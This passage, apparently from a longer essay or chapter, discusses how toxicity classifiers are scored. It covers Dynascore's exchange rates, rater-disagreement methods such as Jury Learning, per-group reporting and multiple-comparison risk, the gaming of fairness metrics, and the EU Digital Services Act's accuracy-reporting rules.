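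In *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky drew on economics to make a general argument against ranking models by accuracy alone. They compared a leaderboard to a consumer who cares only about accuracy. Practitioners choosing a model also care about its size, speed, energy use and fairness, but doing badly on these does not lower its rank. They proposed that leaderboards report these measures so that each practitioner could work out a model's value for their own purpose.

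Dynascore, introduced in 2021 on the benchmarking site Dynabench, combines accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness into one score, using weights set by the user. It converts these measures to a common unit with exchange rates estimated from the models already on the leaderboard. If fairness typically changes by two points for each point of accuracy between adjacent models in the ranking, a point of fairness counts as half a point of accuracy before the user's weight is applied.

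The formula's exchange rate between metrics depends on which models researchers happened to build, which has no obvious connection with how much harm a wrongly deleted post does. The fairness component tests whether predictions change when gendered words and names are swapped, so a toxicity classifier that flags everything passes perfectly. The formula also takes in the preferences of the people who deploy models, but not those of the commenters whose posts are deleted.

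### Scoring against people who disagree

All the scores so far compare a classifier with one label per post. In most datasets that label is a majority vote. In the overview of its fourth Kaggle competition, Jigsaw acknowledged that majority votes on toxicity discard meaningful information. That competition asked raters which of two comments was more toxic, which is easier to answer than whether a single comment is toxic. However, people tend to choose at random when neither comment is toxic.

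Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic. A classifier that flags it matches the majority label but contradicts two raters. On a test set made up entirely of such comments, a classifier with a perfect F1 would match only 60% of the individual judgements.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) adjusts classifier scores to account for disagreement between raters. Some of that disagreement is noise, because the same rater may label the same comment differently on different days. The method estimates how consistent raters are with themselves, uses this to infer each rater's stable opinion, and scores the classifier against those individual opinions. On a comment toxicity task, this lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. Much of the remaining gap between 0.73 and 1 reflects stable disagreement between raters, which no classifier that gives everyone the same answer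 can resolve.

Counting every rater equally does not protect a minority, though. If one rater in five speaks African American English and the other four misread a harmless tweet as hateful, a classifier that flags it agrees with 80% of the raters. This is an improvement on majority labels, which would count the flag as fully correct, but the classifier still scores higher for flagging the tweet than for leaving it alone.

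*Jury Learning*, a 2022 follow-up by Gordon and colleagues, lets the developer decide whose opinion counts. Its model learns to predict how each rater would label a post. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as a majority of women and Black jurors for a site where they are the main targets of abuse. The system then samples matching raters and returns the jury's predicted verdict. When moderators and other practitioners composed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

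The same idea can be used to test a classifier by scoring it against several juries and publishing all the results. A developer can still pick a jury to get a preferred outcome. Defenders can fairly answer that a majority vote is also a jury, one whose members the crowdsourcing platform picked without anyone recording the choice. The method is hard to apply in practice because it needs each rater's separate labels and some information about who the raters are. It also predicts a group's opinion poorly if few of its members took part. Even then, a model's guess at people's opinions is a weak substitute for asking them when 40 disputed posts decide the comparison.

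### Results for each group, with no total

The last proposal is to report the measures separately, without a combined fairness score. A paper would give each group's sample size and error rates, with uncertainty intervals, next to F1 or AUC for the whole test set. Readers could then decide how much weight to give each measure.

A competition or leaderboard can't use a table like that to rank a hundred entries. This matters less to someone choosing a classifier for one site, who has only a few candidates and knows which groups use the site.

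Reporting more scores also raises the chance that one will improve by luck. Measuring three group AUCs for each of eight identities gives 24 results. If a debiasing method changed nothing and the results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one showed a significant improvement at the usual 5% level. The results overlap in practice, which lowers that chance, but if a paper reports only the four identities with gains, readers can't tell whether those gains are due to luck.

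The standard remedy is to name the measures in advance. Marchenko and Somov did this for five follow-up studies, writing down 18 predictions and the criterion for judging each. Five predictions held, nine failed and four held in part. One of the failures would have become a success if they had recalculated a threshold after seeing the data. They also corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, which requires no new data and can be done in any paper that reports results by group.

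### Gaming a fairness score

Developers will optimize for whatever measure is used to pick the winner. But trivial tricks that score well on gap measures fail on some of the proposed measures. For example, a classifier that flags nothing has a worst-group accuracy of zero and a competition score of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The competition score covers a fixed list of identities, so a team could still correct its model's treatment of only those and leave comments about Hindus or wheelchair users as they were. *WILDS* merges smaller identities into larger ones and drops mental illness, because reliable estimates need hundreds of comments. These decisions make statistical sense, but they also let developers see which groups they can neglect without penalty. Testing on identities held back from debiasing is a partial defence. None of the debiasing modules in *MAFIA* dealt with mental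 illness, yet the combined model improved on comments about it, which is better evidence of a general improvement than any gain on an identity the training had targeted.

The best entry among thousands will also look better than it is, for the same reason the best of 36 prompts did. Scoring the winner on a fresh test set would measure how much its original score was inflated.

### What platforms have to publish

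Unlike researchers, online services in the European Union must report some measures by law. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires services above a minimum size to publish reports on their content moderation at least once a year. If a service uses automated tools, its report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and break these indicators down by each official EU language.

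Neither article requires a breakdown by the group a post targets or the group its author belongs to. A platform can therefore comply by reporting one error rate for all English posts, which would combine African American English with every other variety. Arabic and Turkish are not official EU languages, so the duty to report by language does not cover them, however many people in Europe post in them.

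The Act's text also gives no method for calculating accuracy, so two platforms that both publish 95% could be measuring different things. A platform that counted only successfully appealed removals as errors would leave out every wrongly deleted post whose author did not pursue an appeal, along with every attack the classifier missed. Precision on a sample of flagged posts and accuracy on all posts would both fit the wording, and for the running classifier those figures are 61% and 94%.
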